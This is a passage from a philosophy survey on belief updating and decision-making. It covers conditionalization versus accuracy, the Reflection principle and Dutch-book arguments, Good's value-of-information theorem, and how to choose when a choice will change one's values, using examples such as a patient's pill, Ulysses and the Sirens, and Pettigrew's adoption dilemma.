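The patient can easily tell which scan result she got. In *Conditionalization Does Not (in General) Maximize Expected Accuracy*, Schoenfield (2017) points out that evidence isn't always this clear. Suppose you are about to turn on the radio and might learn that it is raining in Singapore. It could be raining there without your learning it, perhaps because you hear only static. The claim that it is raining then differs from the claim that you have learned that it is raining, so the theorem no longer applies.

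Someone might object that you really learn only how the radio sounds to you, and that you can't fail to notice that. Schoenfield answers that you might not notice that the reporter has a British accent, or pauses before the word "Singapore". Small children also seem to learn about the world before they can think about their own experiences.

Schoenfield proves that the most accurate policy in general is to conditionalize on having learned E, rather than on E itself. The proof is much the same as before. Several of the things you might learn could be true together, but only one of them can be the whole of what you learn, so you can divide up the possibilities by which one it is.

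A game with three cups shows the difference. A ball is equally likely to be under any of them, and you guess cup 2. Bonnie, who knows where the ball is, will then lift an empty cup other than cup 2. If cups 1 and 3 are both empty, she will choose between them at random. Suppose she lifts cup 1. If you conditionalize on the fact that the ball isn't under cup 1, you will give cups 2 and 3 a credence of 1/2 each. If you conditionalize on the fact that you learned this, you will give cup 2 a credence of 1/3 and cup 3 a credence of 2/3, because Bonnie had to lift cup 1 if the ball was under cup 3, but had only an even chance of lifting it if the ball was under cup 2.

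The first policy's total penalty across the three cups is always 0.5. The second policy's total is 8/9 when your guess was right and 2/9 when it was wrong, so its expected penalty is 1/3 × 8/9 + 2/3 × 2/9, or about 0.44.

Most players would notice which cup Bonnie lifted. If their evidence includes this, ordinary conditionalization also gives cup 2 a credence of 1/3. The two rules differ only for someone who can learn something without being certain that she has learned it. Externalists about evidence think this can happen, and internalists deny it.

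### Using the cups in place of a pill

Gallow (2018), in *Updating for Externalists*, argues that an externalist who conditionalizes could raise her credence in almost anything she liked. He credits the argument to Salow. Suppose a woman has a credence of 1/3 that she is popular and would like it to be higher. She asks a friend who knows the truth to put a ball under cup 2 if she is popular, and otherwise to toss a coin to choose between cups 1 and 3. The friend then lifts an empty cup other than cup 2. If she conditionalizes only on the ball not being under that cup, her credence that she is popular rises to 1/2, whichever cup it was. Repeating the game raises it to 2/3, then 4/5, then 8/9.

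Each round doubles the odds she gives to being popular, whether or not she is. If someone knew whether the patient would recover, seven rounds would raise the patient's credence in recovery from 0.1 to 0.93. She wouldn't need to take a pill or forget anything. She could also foresee the rise, which would violate the Reflection principle that her present credence should match the credence she expects to have later.

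Gallow thinks no sensible theory could count this as rational inquiry. Salow concludes that externalism is false, but Gallow thinks externalists should give up conditionalization instead. He accepts that his cup examples are too simple, since most externalists would agree that a player knows something about how her own credences have changed. The argument works only if there are real cases with the same structure in which the agent lacks such knowledge.

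Gallow's replacement rule allows for mistakes in responding to evidence. He imagines a screen that shows a number from 1 to 4 and four buttons arranged in a circle, each of which sets your credences differently. You try to press the button that matches the screen, but your hand shakes. Suppose all four numbers are equally likely, and you press the right button 80% of the time and each of its neighbours 10% of the time, without noticing your mistakes. If button 2 made you certain that the screen showed 2, your expected penalty after pressing it would be 0.2 × 2 = 0.4. If it instead gave you a credence of 0.8 in 2 and 0.1 each in 1 and 3, your expected penalty would fall to 0.34. For someone certain that she will never slip, Gallow's rule is the same as Schoenfield's.

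### Acting on a plan without knowing that it applies

Zendejas Medina defends ordinary conditionalization for externalists. One of his cases adapts an old sceptical puzzle. Suppose you are about to open your eyes and know that you will seem to see your hand. You think it 90% likely that the hand will be real and 10% likely that a demon will deceive you. Externalists such as Timothy Williamson hold that if the hand is real, you learn that you have a hand, but if you are being deceived, you learn only that you seem to see one.

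| Rule | Credence in a hand if it is real | Credence in a hand if a demon is deceiving you | Expected penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditionalize on what you learn | 1 | 0.9 | 0.081 |
| Conditionalize on having learned it | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Schoenfield's rule gives a perfect score because only a deceived person would learn so little. But a deceived person can't tell how little she has learned, so it is hard to see how she could follow the rule.

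Zendejas Medina explains this with a poker player who plans to raise if she has the best hand. If she has it but can't see the other players' cards, she isn't required to raise, because she doesn't know she has it. Similarly, a person who has learned E may not know that she has learned it. She is therefore required to carry out her best plan for E, but not her best plan for having learned E. The best plan for E is to conditionalize on E, by the same reasoning that the original theorem uses for each piece of evidence.

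This is a good account of what to believe after learning E. But someone who chooses a whole policy in advance and cares only about accuracy should still prefer the policy in the second row of the table, if she could follow it. Anyone could also still use Gallow's cups, if such games are possible. The account defends conditionalization by giving up the claim that an agent should always expect conditionalizing to be the most accurate policy.

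An externalist could try to keep that claim by distinguishing adopting a rule from following it. Someone who glances at a clock with no numerals may learn that the time is between 4:04 and 4:06 but think she has learned that it is between 4:05 and 4:07. She will then misapply whichever rule she has adopted. Schoenfield's theorem compares the results of following different rules, so it doesn't settle which rule a fallible person should adopt.

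This reply doesn't restore conditionalization's advantage for someone who rarely makes such mistakes. Suppose you mistake which cup Bonnie lifted one time in ten, wherever the ball is. You should expect a penalty of about 0.57 if you adopt the policy of giving your guess a credence of 1/2, and about 0.53 if you adopt the policy of giving it 1/3. The second policy remains better as long as you are wrong less than a quarter of the time. More generally, if one rule would be more accurate for someone who never misidentified her evidence, it keeps its advantage when the risk of error is small enough, provided that she applies it on the assumption that she has identified her evidence correctly.

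### Plans for an agent who expects to slip

Sometimes an agent knows that its risk of error is large. In *Bridging Rationality and Accuracy* (2015), Schoenfield describes a pilot who calculates that she has enough fuel to reach Hawaii. Ground control then warns her that at her altitude she may have hypoxia, a shortage of oxygen that impairs reasoning. Pilots flying that high are right only half the time about how far they can fly.

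Suppose the pilot's instruments and maps settle whether she has enough fuel, but working it out takes complicated reasoning. Flying high doesn't make them less reliable. If she could be sure of reasoning correctly, she would do best to believe whatever they support and ignore the warning, and her penalty would be zero. But if she plans to do that and is hypoxic, she will probably trust her own calculation and be certain of the wrong answer half the time, for an expected penalty of 0.5. If she instead plans to have a credence of 0.5 after any such warning, her expected penalty will be 0.25.

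According to Schoenfield, ignoring the warning is the best plan to follow, but moving to 0.5 is the best plan to make. The two often differ in ordinary life. For example, someone who wants to leave at 10:30 but always leaves half an hour later than planned should plan to leave at 10:00.

The pilot therefore has a motive to give up conditionalization even if she cares only about accuracy. But her new policy gives her a credence of 0.5 in something her evidence guarantees, which breaks the laws of probability. Schoenfield also admits that judging plans by the results of making them may commit a person to accepting bribes like Emily's. She suggests that "rational" may be ambiguous. When deciding how to form our own beliefs, we may want the best plan to make, but for other purposes we may want the best plan to follow.

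Topey argues in *Best Laid Plans* that the two standards always favour the same policy when applied to the same agent. Greaves and Wallace compare only policies that the agent is able to follow, and their agent has no cognitive limits except her lack of information. The pilot can't count on believing what her instruments support, so the comparison for her should leave out that policy and include moving to 0.5, which she can count on doing. On this view, Schoenfield's two plans suit two different agents, one who reasons perfectly and one who may be short of oxygen. Topey's point makes the choice between the standards less important, but the pilot still shouldn't trust her own calculation.

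### A bad plan but a good disposition

In *Plans, Learning, and Deferring*, Horowitz (2025) argues that conditionalization can be a bad plan even for someone who carries it out perfectly. She assumes that people judge a plan in advance by how accurate they expect their beliefs to be if they carry it out.

In her example, Horowitz is at a pet shop choosing between a green lizard, a red salamander and a spotted salamander. She wants you to be right, so she will buy the red salamander if you believe her pet is red and the spotted one if you believe it is spotted. If you have no opinion, she will toss a coin. You then learn that the pet is a salamander.

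If you conditionalize, you have a credence of 0.5 that the pet is red. Horowitz then tosses her coin, and your penalty is 0.25 either way. If you had planned to be certain that the pet was red, it would have been red, and your penalty would have been zero. The plan to be certain has better results, although you have no more reason to expect red than spotted. Bob was in a similar position at the chasm, where his chance of success matched his credence. Horowitz takes such cases to show that we shouldn't judge rules for updating as plans.

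She traces the problem to what a planner can take for granted. If you plan to believe that a lizard is green, you might first ask how likely the pet is to be green if it is a lizard. But you will carry out the plan only if you learn that it is a lizard, and taking that into account too leads to Schoenfield's rule. You can also take for granted that you will believe the pet is green, and this causes the trouble with the salamander. If the plan is rational, you can even assume that your belief will be rational, but then you would ignore any evidence that you were reasoning badly, such as the pilot's warning.

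Horowitz suggests defending conditionalization as a disposition, which we can assess from the outside. For example, Connie and Donnie both think that a certain pet is almost certainly green if it is a lizard. When they learn that it is a lizard, Connie conditionalizes and becomes confident that it is green. Donnie becomes confident that it is blue, which is a mistake by his own standards. Super-Connie also takes into account everything else that is true when she updates, including things she hasn't learned. She will be more accurate than Connie, but Horowitz still prefers Connie's disposition because rationality doesn't require omniscience. A rational person responds only to what she has learned, and in a way that fits her earlier opinions.

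Horowitz says she hasn't worked out this defence in detail. It also uses a different test from Parfit's. He thought it could be rational to acquire a disposition because of its effects. By that test, Super-Connie's disposition is better than Connie's if accuracy is the only effect that matters. Horowitz can prefer Connie's only because she judges dispositions by how well they fit the evidence.

### Where the two standards agree

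For the patient awaiting her scan, following the evidence is the policy with the best expected accuracy, because she will know which result she got, she can do the arithmetic, and her opinion won't affect the outcome. Many ordinary questions are like this, and anyone who wants to be right about them has good reason to conditionalize.

The standards can disagree when an agent can't tell what she has learned, when she expects to reason badly, or when her opinion will change the facts. The most accurate policy may then depend on something she can't know at the time, as in the demon case, or require her to pick an answer for no reason, as in the pet shop. The pilot's case is less clear because the warning is part of her evidence, so a pilot who moves to 0.5 could say that she is following all of her evidence.

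Even where the standards agree about accuracy, they may disagree once something else matters. If the drug would spare the patient months of fear, she could have good reason to take it even while accepting that it would raise her expected penalty from 0.0675 to 0.18.

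## How should an agent treat beliefs it knows it will come to hold?

The patient waiting for her scan expects to change her mind. A clear scan will raise her credence in recovery from 0.1 to 0.4, and an unclear one will lower it to 0.025. She thinks these results have probabilities of 0.2 and 0.8, so her expected credence after the scan is 0.2 × 0.4 + 0.8 × 0.025 = 0.1, the same as now. But a patient who plans to take the pill knows that she will soon be certain of recovery, which raises the question of whether she should be certain already.

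### Reflection and the flying drug

A principle called Reflection implies that she should. Van Fraassen (1995), in *Belief and the Problem of Ulysses and the Sirens*, defends the principle, which he first proposed in 1984. If Cr₀ stands for an agent's credences now and Cr₁ for her credences at some later time, it requires that

Cr₀(A | Cr₁(A) = r) = r.

In words, on the supposition that she will later have credence r in A, her credence in A now should be r. She treats her later self as an expert, as she might a weather forecaster. If she doesn't know what she will come to think, her present credence should be the average of the credences she might later have, weighted by how likely she thinks each is.

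David Christensen's counterexample to Reflection involves a drug called LSQ, which makes people 99% confident that they can fly by flapping their arms. If you are certain you will take it tonight, Reflection implies that you should be 99% confident now. But that you will take LSQ is no evidence that you can fly. *Distorted Reflection* (Briggs 2009) collects this and other counterexamples, including William Talbott's about memory. Suppose you are eating spaghetti, and you know you will eventually forget this meal and remember only that you have spaghetti one night in ten. Reflection implies that your credence that you are eating spaghetti should be 0.1, even though you can see it on your plate.

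The pill is another counterexample. The patient's current credence in recovery, given that she takes the pill and becomes certain she will recover, should be 0.3, because that is the recovery rate among people who take it.

### Losing 96p

The main argument for Reflection is that people who violate it will accept bets that together are sure to lose them money. Suppose your credence that you can fly is 0.01 today and will be 0.99 tomorrow, after the drug. A bookmaker offers you 2p today for a ticket that will pay its holder £1 if you can fly. You think the ticket is worth 1p, so you sell it to him. Tomorrow you will think it is worth 99p, so you will buy it back when he offers it for 98p. You will then have lost 96p whether or not you can fly.

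The bookmaker can also profit if you aren't sure that you will take the drug. Suppose a coin toss will decide whether you take it, and you trade at prices you think are exactly fair. He buys the ticket for 1p on the condition that you take the drug, and if you do, he sells it back for 99p. These trades cost you 98p if you take the drug and nothing if you don't. He adds a side bet at even odds, in which you win 49p if you take the drug and lose 49p if you don't, so you lose 49p overall in both cases.

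Christensen thinks this shows only that your beliefs today conflict with your beliefs tomorrow. The bookmaker could make the same 96p by buying the ticket from a sober person for 2p and selling it to another who is drugged for 98p, but that wouldn't make the sober person irrational. In *Epistemic Self-Respect* (Christensen, 2007), he argues that it can even be rational to distrust your present beliefs. Suppose psychologists tell you that most people, probably including you, have a credence of about 0.0001 that they are the Messiah. Supposing you do, you should think the chance that you are the Messiah is far lower, less than one in a million.

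Briggs rejects Christensen's general claim that beliefs at different times needn't fit together. If it were true, the betting argument for conditionalization would fail too, and people couldn't make plans. Briggs distinguishes incoherence from self-doubt, which is suspecting that one's beliefs are or will be incoherent. To tell them apart, Briggs asks how the bets you actually made would have turned out in other circumstances, including ones in which you would have had different beliefs. Suppose the coin keeps you off the drug, so you make only the 1p bet and the side bet, and lose 49p. Those same two bets would have won you 50p if you had taken the drug and been unable to fly. By contrast, an agent whose credences break the laws of probability makes bets that lose in every circumstance.

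If you take the drug, you will fail to conditionalize, which Briggs counts as incoherent. But your low credence today is only part of accurately predicting that failure. *Dutch Books, Coherence, and Logical Consistency* reaches a similar verdict with a different test. It counts an agent as incoherent only if her bets would lose under every interpretation of the claims involved. The argument for the laws of probability passes this test, but the argument for Reflection fails it.

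You could avoid the loss by becoming 99% confident today that you can fly, but giving your wallet to a friend would be safer.

### When to trust a later self

According to Briggs's Qualified Reflection, an agent should obey Reflection if she is certain that she will update by conditionalizing and that whatever she takes herself to have learned will be true. This principle follows from the laws of probability if we assume that she knows her own credences, that her total new evidence will be exactly one of the possible bodies of evidence, and that she is certain conditionalization is the right rule. The patient waiting for her scan can meet these conditions unless she plans to take the pill, which she knows will make her certain without evidence.

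Few people are certain that they will always reason well. Briggs therefore adds a formula that allows for expected mistakes:

Cr₀(A | Cr₁(A) = r) = r − D,

where D is the amount by which the agent expects r to exceed the credence that her later evidence will support. In an example adapted from Patrick Maher, you are 90% sure that your friend Persi, a magician, knows how a coin landed. If he doesn't know, he will guess, and he is so persuasive that you will be certain of whatever he tells you. If he says heads, there is a 0.9 chance that he knows and a 0.05 chance that he has guessed correctly, so your evidence will support a credence of 0.95. D is therefore 0.05. For the flying drug it is 0.98, and for the patient's pill it is 0.7.

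A scientist in a small town thinks she has made a great discovery. She also knows that most scientists in her position come to doubt their discoveries within three months, and are right to. Luc Bovens offered a case like this as a counterexample to Reflection, since expecting evidence against a hypothesis seems different from having it. Briggs thinks the scientist should lower her credence now, provided she expects the later evidence to be true and not misleading. That seems right, because the track record of such discoveries is already evidence about hers.

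It can be harder to tell whether a change will be an improvement. Briggs imagines an agnostic considering a doctorate at William James University, where all the professors believe that people can choose their beliefs. She expects that studying there would make her 90% confident that God exists. She should treat that future belief as evidence if she thinks the doctorate would teach her to notice evidence she has been missing, but not if she thinks it would ruin her judgement. If she thinks it might do either, she is in much the same position as Persi's friend and should give her future belief some weight.

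### Van Fraassen's answer

Van Fraassen came to think that arguments about bets were a poor basis for discussing Reflection. He instead imagines a forecaster who announces at 6 p.m. that there is a 50% chance of rain, then updates his forecast overnight by following a manual. Someone studies the manual and finds that the 8 a.m. forecast will be below 20% whatever data arrive. The evening forecast is clearly defective. Van Fraassen concludes that a person's opinion must lie within the range of opinions she thinks she might later have.

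Ulysses seems to be a counterexample. He knows that when he hears the Sirens he will want to steer towards the rocks, and he rightly thinks this would be a disaster. Van Fraassen replies that Ulysses either will or won't be in control of his opinions. If he will, he should commit himself to changing them only for good reasons. Van Fraassen compares him with a scientist who discovers that a dietary deficiency causes people to believe in materialism, and that her own diet will be deficient for the next five years. She shouldn't predict that she will become a materialist the way she might predict that her hair will turn grey. Since she has been warned, she should resolve not to let the deficiency change her mind.

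Van Fraassen thinks that if Ulysses won't be in control, what he shouts from the mast won't express his opinion, any more than what a person says in her sleep expresses hers. Reflection then doesn't apply to that time, just as it doesn't apply to a time when he will be dead.

This answer is less convincing when a person is only partly out of control. Maher describes someone who is sure that he will be overconfident after ten drinks. Van Fraassen calls the case unrealistic, because nobody can be sure what drinking will do to him. But the patient knows exactly what her pill will do, and her certainty will guide her plans for months, as beliefs normally do. Van Fraassen could say that she is choosing to mismanage her opinions, which he thinks people may sometimes do, since rational belief needn't always come first. He would still have to call her present credences incoherent. Briggs can accept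 them, which seems better, since a credence of 0.3 fits what she knows about the pill.

### Binding a later self

In Homer's story, Ulysses blocks his crew's ears and has them tie him to the mast so that he can hear the Sirens without steering the ship onto the rocks. Jon Elster used the story to illustrate precommitment, in which a person restricts her own later options. In *The Paradox of Empathy*, L. A. Paul notes that in the standard cases, the person knows that a later urge will be destructive and prefers on reflection not to give in to it. For example, someone who can't resist ice cream might refuse to keep any in the house.

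The ropes stop Ulysses from acting on his later opinions but don't change them, whereas Parfit's householder used a drug to change his state of mind. The patient could use both methods by writing her will and saying her goodbyes before she takes the pill. In the earlier calculation, the pill had an expected utility of 23 because she valued dying unprepared at −10. If she prepares first, she can no longer die unprepared, and the pill's expected utility rises to 0.3 × 100 + 0.7 × 0 = 30. She should then take it even if she values an unprepared death at −30, which made the pill a bad choice before.

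Binding a later self can also stop it from using what it has learned. If you know that Persi will make you certain of heads, you could ask a friend to stop you from betting at all, but then you couldn't profit from what Persi knows. It would be better to have your friend stop you from paying more than 95p for a ticket that pays £1 if the coin landed heads. That limit allows for the distortion you expect and still lets you act on the evidence.

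### Good's theorem

An agent might also consider refusing information to protect her later self. The statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that, under standard assumptions, free information never lowers the expected utility of a decision. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell 2024) identifies forerunners of the proof in an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey and a 1931 paper by Hosiasson.

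Whatever an agent learns, she can still do what she would have done without learning it. If she plans to do that whatever she learns, her expected utility is the same as if she had acted at once. If some result would make a different act better, she can raise her expected utility by planning to switch when she gets that result.

Suppose the patient is deciding whether to pay now for a course that begins next year. For her, paying has a utility of 10 if she recovers and −2 if she dies, and not paying has a utility of 0. Without a scan, the expected utility of paying is 0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × (−2) = −0.8, so she shouldn't pay. After a clear scan, the expected utility is 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × (−2) = 2.8, and after an unclear one it is 0.025 × 10 + 0.975 × (−2) = −1.7.

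| What she does | After a clear scan | After an unclear scan | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decides without the scan | Doesn't pay | Doesn't pay | 0 |
| Sees the scan and conditionalizes | Pays | Doesn't pay | 0.2 × 2.8 = 0.56 |
| Sees the scan on the drug that makes every result look clear | Pays | Pays | −0.8 |

The scan is worth having if she will conditionalize, but if she is on the drug, she would do better to refuse it, even though the information is free. She would do better still if her sister looked at the scan and decided for her, because that would restore the 0.56.

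Schwarz, in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, calls the conclusion clearly false as a general claim. The information has to be free in every sense, so a scan that would terrify the patient doesn't qualify. Getting it also mustn't affect anything that determines whether her choices succeed. When she takes the drug, the assumption that she will conditionalize fails. Graves (1989), in *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics*, extends the result to agents who learn nothing for certain and update by a more general rule, but that doesn't help someone whose judgement the evidence will damage. *Can free evidence be bad?* shows that the result doesn't carry over to agents with imprecise credences, such as a credence somewhere between 0.1 and 0.3.

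### Mental corruption

The patient knows that the drug will distort her judgement, but Paul is interested in cases where people disagree about whether a change would be a distortion. Paul starts from the plausible idea that anyone who cares about truth should be willing to consider evidence against their own views. To assess someone else's testimony about an unfamiliar way of life, a person may have to imagine that life from the inside, which Paul calls taking the other's epistemic stance. But doing so might change how the person judges evidence, a risk Paul calls mental corruption.

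Paul changes the story of Ulysses to illustrate the problem. In her version, the Sirens' song wrecks no ships, but it permanently changes everyone who hears it. The listeners say it taught them a profound truth, while everyone else thinks they have lost the ability to see what happened to them. Nobody is in a neutral position to decide who is right. Ulysses would normally make such a choice by imagining how he would react, but imagining the song accurately enough would change him too, so he can't find out what it would do to him without taking the risk.

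Paul thinks a religious sceptic may be in a similar position. A believer tells him that he can't assess the evidence for God until he opens himself to a sense of the divine. The theologian John Calvin thought people had a capacity for such a sense, and the philosopher Alvin Plantinga compares knowing God in this way with knowing the taste of honey. The sceptic fears that the experience would leave him believing for reasons he now regards as bad. He would then approve of the change, but by standards it had given him. A believer asked to see the world as a sceptic does has the same reason to refuse. Paul concludes that closed-mindedness can be rational, a result she finds "repugnant".

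Her argument shows that a person can't assume she will be the best judge of such a change afterwards. It is less clear that she should therefore refuse it. Briggs's agnostic could assign a probability to the university corrupting her, and the sceptic could do the same for his conversion. He could ask whether converts have become worse at judging matters that he and they agree on how to check, or talk to people who have converted and later changed back. Paul accepts that other people's reports are relevant in a similar case, choosing whether to exchange one's sight for an unknown new sense, but thinks a person can't learn from them who she would become.

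Paul's case for refusing depends on more than the risk of error. She thinks the sceptic would be replacing himself with someone he can't recognize as his own future self, and that preserving himself matters more than gathering evidence. This is a practical reason for avoiding evidence, and it wouldn't persuade someone who cared only about the truth. It also protects whatever outlook a person starts with, so a cult member could use it as easily as a sceptic. Any experience that will transform a person's values raises the same question of whether she should give such weight to remaining who she is.

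### When the evidence gets worse

According to Reflection, an agent should respect what her later self will think. In *Dynamic Rationality and Disproportionate Belief*, Schwarz (2025) argues that she should sometimes respect what her earlier self thought, even when her present evidence no longer supports it.

Suppose you spend a week building an exact duplicate of your brain in a vat. On Monday you are rightly confident that you aren't a brain in a vat. On Friday you switch the duplicate on, and it has the same experiences and apparent memories as you. If your evidence now consists only of what you and the duplicate share, it fits your being the duplicate just as well as your being the original. Someone who always matches her beliefs to her present evidence would therefore lower her credence that she isn't a brain in a vat to 1/2. Schwarz thinks you should stay confident, because you have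 learned nothing that you would have regarded on Monday as a reason for doubt.

He adds that if you follow your present evidence, you can foresee that your beliefs will become less accurate. You will also lose money. Suppose you have duplicated your whole body as well. On Monday you would happily pay 90 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if you once went to school. By the end of the week you would think the ticket was worth about 50 cents, since the duplicate never went to school, and you would sell it back for 60 cents.

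You could choose what to believe by manipulating your evidence. Suppose you find a lump in your neck that may be cancer. You have someone make 100 copies of you, exactly like you except that their lumps are certainly harmless. If you follow the rule of believing what your present evidence supports, you should then be at least 99% confident that you are one of the copies and that your lump is harmless. Like Gallow's game with the cups, the scheme would give you a comforting belief, but making copies of yourself has no bearing on whether you have cancer.

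A defender of following the evidence could reply that you have better evidence than your copy, because your memories of going to school are real and the copy's are false. Schwarz answers with an example in which a treasure is equally likely to be in a red, green or blue chest. You look in the red chest on Monday and the green one on Tuesday. If you find the treasure in either, someone will replace your memory that night with a false one of finding that chest empty. Suppose only real memories count as evidence. On Wednesday, if the treasure is in the blue chest, you have real memories of two empty chests, and your credence in blue should be close to 1. If it is in the red or green chest, you have a real memory only of the other one being empty, and your credence in blue should be 1/2. Your credence in blue therefore rises from 1/3 wherever the treasure is, so you could again use the procedure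 to make yourself believe something comforting. Schwarz thinks you should stay at 1/3 for each chest, because you know that your memories on Wednesday won't depend on what you saw.

Other philosophers, such as Brian Hedden, hold that only your present state of mind determines what you should believe now. They can object that you may no longer have access to what you believed on Monday, so it can't guide you. Schwarz replies that his rule governs how one state of mind should develop into the next, and doesn't tell you to look up your old beliefs on Friday and adopt them. He also accepts that the rule describes an ideal agent, since real people can't remember everything and may be wise to forget what they won't need.

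If Schwarz is right, he can explain what is wrong with the patient's certainty even if she forgets everything that counts against it. Suppose she forgets the pill and the recovery rates, and remembers only that she usually has good reasons for her opinions. She might then take her certainty as a sign that she once had good evidence, and her present evidence might partly support that certainty. Her certainty is still a mistake judged by how she reached it, because she began with a credence of 0.1 and learned nothing that should have raised it above 0.3.

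## Which values should decide when the choice will change one's values?

Someone who doesn't want children may know that she would want them once she had one. In *Choosing for Changing Selves*, Pettigrew (2018) describes struggling for more than a decade over whether to adopt. He ranked time with friends above time with a child, but he had watched other people become parents and reverse that ranking. His present values favored staying childless, while the values he might have as a parent favored adopting.

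Changes of belief are easier to judge than changes of values because a person's earlier and later selves are both trying to get the facts right. Pettigrew compares these selves to a group of people. If you have to decide for people who want the same things but disagree about the facts, you can listen to everyone, form your own best estimate and act on it, and nobody can call that unfair. But if they want different things and you act only on what you want, they have a complaint, however well you understand their wishes. Likewise, a person's later beliefs may be evidence about the world, but Pettigrew thinks her later wants aren't evidence of anything her present wants are supposed to match.

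Philosophers who think that values can be correct or incorrect would disagree. On a view like Ralph Wedgwood's, a person's values are her estimates of what is really worth having. If so, a new mother who says that holding her baby taught her the importance of family may have learned something, and she could have deferred to her later self in advance, as she might to a better-informed forecaster. Pettigrew accepts that some things are objectively worse than others, as the end of the world is worse than a scratched finger. But this solution requires a fact about exactly how much better or worse parenthood is than a childless life, and he finds it very hard to believe that there is one.

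Some apparent changes of value don't raise the problem. Suppose Erik's pension scheme offers him a trip to a theme park on his ninetieth birthday for an extra £50 now. He loves roller coasters but expects to hate them at ninety, so he should refuse. He wants physical enjoyment at both ages, and only what gives it to him will change.

### Deciding by present values

Pettigrew retells Parfit's story of a young Russian nobleman, a socialist who will one day inherit vast estates. The nobleman wants to give the land to the peasants who farm it, but he has seen other young socialists lose their ideals. He signs a document that will transfer the land when his father dies, and that only his wife can cancel. He makes her promise to refuse if he ever asks her to cancel it. Years later his father dies, and the nobleman, now a conservative, asks her to cancel the document. Parfit thinks she should refuse.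 Someone who has received a promise can usually release the person who made it, but Parfit thinks the older man can't, because in an ethically important sense he is not the man she promised.

Ulysses had an easier decision than the nobleman because he would be glad of the ropes once the ship was past the rocks. The nobleman expects to resent his document for the rest of his life.

The simplest view is that a person should always decide by her present values. On this view, the young nobleman was right to bind himself, and an agent who follows it will usually have a reason to protect its values from change. The view can take later selves into account, since a woman who cares now about being happy in ten years can weigh that happiness when she decides. But if she doesn't care about it, she makes no mistake, on this view, by ignoring it.

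Appealing to present values also can't explain why the young man in the story seems to deserve his wife's support. A young landowner who fears becoming a socialist might make his wife promise to keep the estate in the family. Judged by his present values, he is equally right to bind himself. Readers who side with the first man and not the second may be responding to what each wants to do with the land, rather than to whether the earlier or later self decides.

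### Deciding by later values

The opposite view is that each part of a life should be judged by the values the person has while living it. On this view, Pettigrew should adopt a child if he would value parenthood more as a parent than he would value childlessness if he didn't adopt. The view also gives the right answer about Erik and the theme park.

But this view would permit almost any change that leaves a person content. If the drug that makes the patient indifferent to whether she lives also made her delighted with whatever time she had left, she would get everything she then wanted, and the view could imply that she should take it instead of the pill that might save her life. Pettigrew asks what it would mean to value something if you were happy to give up the value whenever another was easier to satisfy.

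People often reason in a similar way when they tell themselves they will be glad they did something. In a case Pettigrew adapts from Elizabeth Harman, Deborah has a virus. If she conceives now, her child will very probably develop an aggressive cancer at around forty, but if she waits three months, there will be no such risk. She knows she will love whichever child she has and won't wish she had had a different one, so if she conceives now, she will be glad she did. But she would be just as glad if she waited, so her strong present preference for a child without the illness should settle the matter.

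Bykvist (2006), in *Prudence for Changing Selves*, considers someone who will regret whatever she does. If she marries, she will prefer being single, and if she stays single, she will prefer being married. Bykvist argues that how she would have felt about a life she never led is irrelevant to what she ought to do for her own good. Suppose these are her ratings:

| Her choice | How she will rate marriage | How she will rate single life |
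|---|---|---|
| Marry | 5 | 8 |
| Stay single | 6 | 3 |

Bykvist's principle removes the 8 and the 6, because they are her ratings of the life she doesn't have. She would give her own life a 5 if she married and a 3 if she stayed single. If nothing else matters, she should marry, even though she will wish she hadn't.

An example from Pettigrew makes this odd-sounding claim plausible. A restaurant offers two menus. On the first, you take a pill that makes you love lemon sorbet, and love dark chocolate ice cream even more, then eat the sorbet. On the second, you take a pill that makes you hate both, though chocolate slightly less, then eat the chocolate. Only the second menu gives you the dessert you will prefer, but the first is obviously the better dinner.

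Bykvist's principle doesn't exclude the woman's present feelings about marriage, since she has those whichever life she later leads, so it leaves open how much they should count against her later ones. In *Well-Being and Changing Preferences*, Bykvist also warns that two natural ideas may conflict in such cases: that a person's preferences determine which life is better for her, and that her desires determine how good each life is. In the table, the married woman prefers single life, but the strength of her desire for the life she has makes marriage the better option.

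### Choosing for a group of selves

Pettigrew's own solution counts both present and later values. He treats a person as a group made up of her past, present and future selves, with the present self deciding for them all. She should rely on her present credences, because they already reflect whatever she knows about her past and future opinions. But she should value each outcome at a weighted average of its worth to the selves who would exist if it came about.

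Suppose that staying childless is worth 6 to a woman now and would still be worth 6 to her later. Parenthood is worth 4 to her now but would be worth 9 to her once she was a parent. If her present self has weight w and her later self has the rest, parenthood is worth

4w + 9(1 − w) = 9 − 5w.

This is more than 6 when w is below 0.6. If both selves count equally, parenthood is worth 6.5 and she should choose it. If her present self has a weight of 0.7, it is worth only 5.5 and she should not.

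She may not be sure that her values will change. If they don't, parenthood will be worth 4 to both selves. If she gives the two selves equal weight and the probability of change is p, the expected value of parenthood is 4 + 2.5p, so she should become a parent only if p is above 0.8.

### How much should each self count?

Parfit notes that theories of self-interest give equal weight to every part of a person's future. Pettigrew thinks that giving equal weight to all of a person's past, present and future selves makes values too easy to abandon, although it may sound just as fair. Suppose a woman in an oppressive society has one past, one present and one future self, and the society is currently worth 2 to each. Campaigning could improve it slightly, to 3 for each self. Or she could learn to approve of the oppression, which would leave her past and present selves at 2 but raise her future self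 to 6. The average is 3 for campaigning and about 3.3 for learning to approve, so with equal weights she should learn to approve instead of campaigning.

Pettigrew therefore suggests that a person give more weight to selves who are more closely connected to her present self, for example because they share her memories, beliefs or values. A past self may also have made sacrifices that benefit her now. For example, Blandine spent years practising music, and missed time with her friends, because she wanted to join a band. Now she wants to study physics. Pettigrew thinks she may reasonably give some weight to her old ambition, much as a student might respect the wishes of a dead grandmother who worked to pay for her family's education. His short piece *Choosing for Changing Selves* (Open for Debate, 2021) describes something like a moral duty to such past selves and to the future selves whom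 a decision will affect, but leaves a lot of room in how much each should count.

Reducing the weight of selves with very different values also addresses the worry about drugs that make people content. If the later parent's weight were fixed at 0.1, a drug that made her value parenthood at 104 would raise parenthood's average to 14, and it would win. To keep the later self from overriding the present one, the weight has to fall as the later self's values become more extreme. In this example, it must be no more than 0.4 when the later self values parenthood at 9, and no more than 0.02 when she values it at 104. Pettigrew argues that the weight will fall in this way, but he doesn't give a formula, and if it fell too slowly, a later self with extreme values could still override the present one.

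The weights also depend on who sets them. The young nobleman will give little weight to the conservative he may become, and thirty years later that conservative will give little weight to the young socialist, apart from any debt he owes him. So both can follow Pettigrew's method and still disagree about the land. They can use the method to take each other into account, but it doesn't give them a neutral way to settle the disagreement.

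### Putting two selves on one scale

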